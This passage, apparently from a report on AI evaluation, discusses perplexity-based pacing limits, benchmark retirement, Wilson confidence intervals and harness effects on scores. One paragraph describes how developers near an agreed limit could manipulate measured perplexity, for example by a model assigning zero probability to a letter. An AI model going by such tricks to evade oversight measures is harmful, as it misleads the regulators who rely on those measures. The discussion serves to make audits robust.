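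Kaplan also objects that companies could alter a model's measured perplexity by changing how they train or test it. Unlike on a leaderboard, a company close to an agreed limit would want its model to look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

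Even honest companies can get loss figures that aren't comparable. If one model splits a text into twice as many tokens as another, and both give the whole text the same probability, the first model's average loss per token is half as large. Ivanov corrected for this, and a shared standard would have to do the same.

Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki had already acknowledged several of these problems, including progress outside pretraining, and that the proposed limits would rest on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures, including overall capability and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki and Kaplan therefore disagree mostly about how much weight to give perplexity. The evidence favours Kaplan on this point, because perplexity missed most of the gains from reasoning and so can't measure progress as a whole. It is still a good way to track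 pretraining, and will keep showing improvements there after many exams have saturated.

### When to retire a benchmark

A benchmark is no longer fit for ranking the leading models once the statistical test that Akhtar and colleagues use cannot distinguish them and an audit finds that most of the remaining failures come from faulty questions. It can still have other uses. A stagnant benchmark is usually worth keeping because it may recover.

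Developers should stop reporting new scores on a test as evidence of ability once its answers have leaked and models have memorised them, as with parts of SWE-bench Verified. A test that is too easy but has not leaked is still useful for comparing smaller models, costs and consistency. Before organisers replace such a test, they should run several systems on both the old and new versions, choosing systems for which neither version is trivial or impossible.

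High scores also need a suitable measure of uncertainty. The usual standard error is zero at 100 per cent, as if a perfect result on 39 tasks proved that a system never fails. Nadgir and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which avoids this. For a perfect score on n tasks, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is

n / (n + 3.84)

If a system completes all 39 tasks in a test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate has a lower end of 91 per cent. To raise the lower end to 99 per cent, the system would have to complete about 380 tasks without a mistake.

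This interval covers only the sampling error from using a limited number of tasks, not the effect of the choice of harness, which changed GPT-5.4's score on CORE-Bench by 44 points. A published score should therefore come with the harness, reasoning setting, test version and number of attempts. For an imitation test, the list should also include the persona prompt, the length of the games, and how the organisers recruited and paid the judges and human witnesses.
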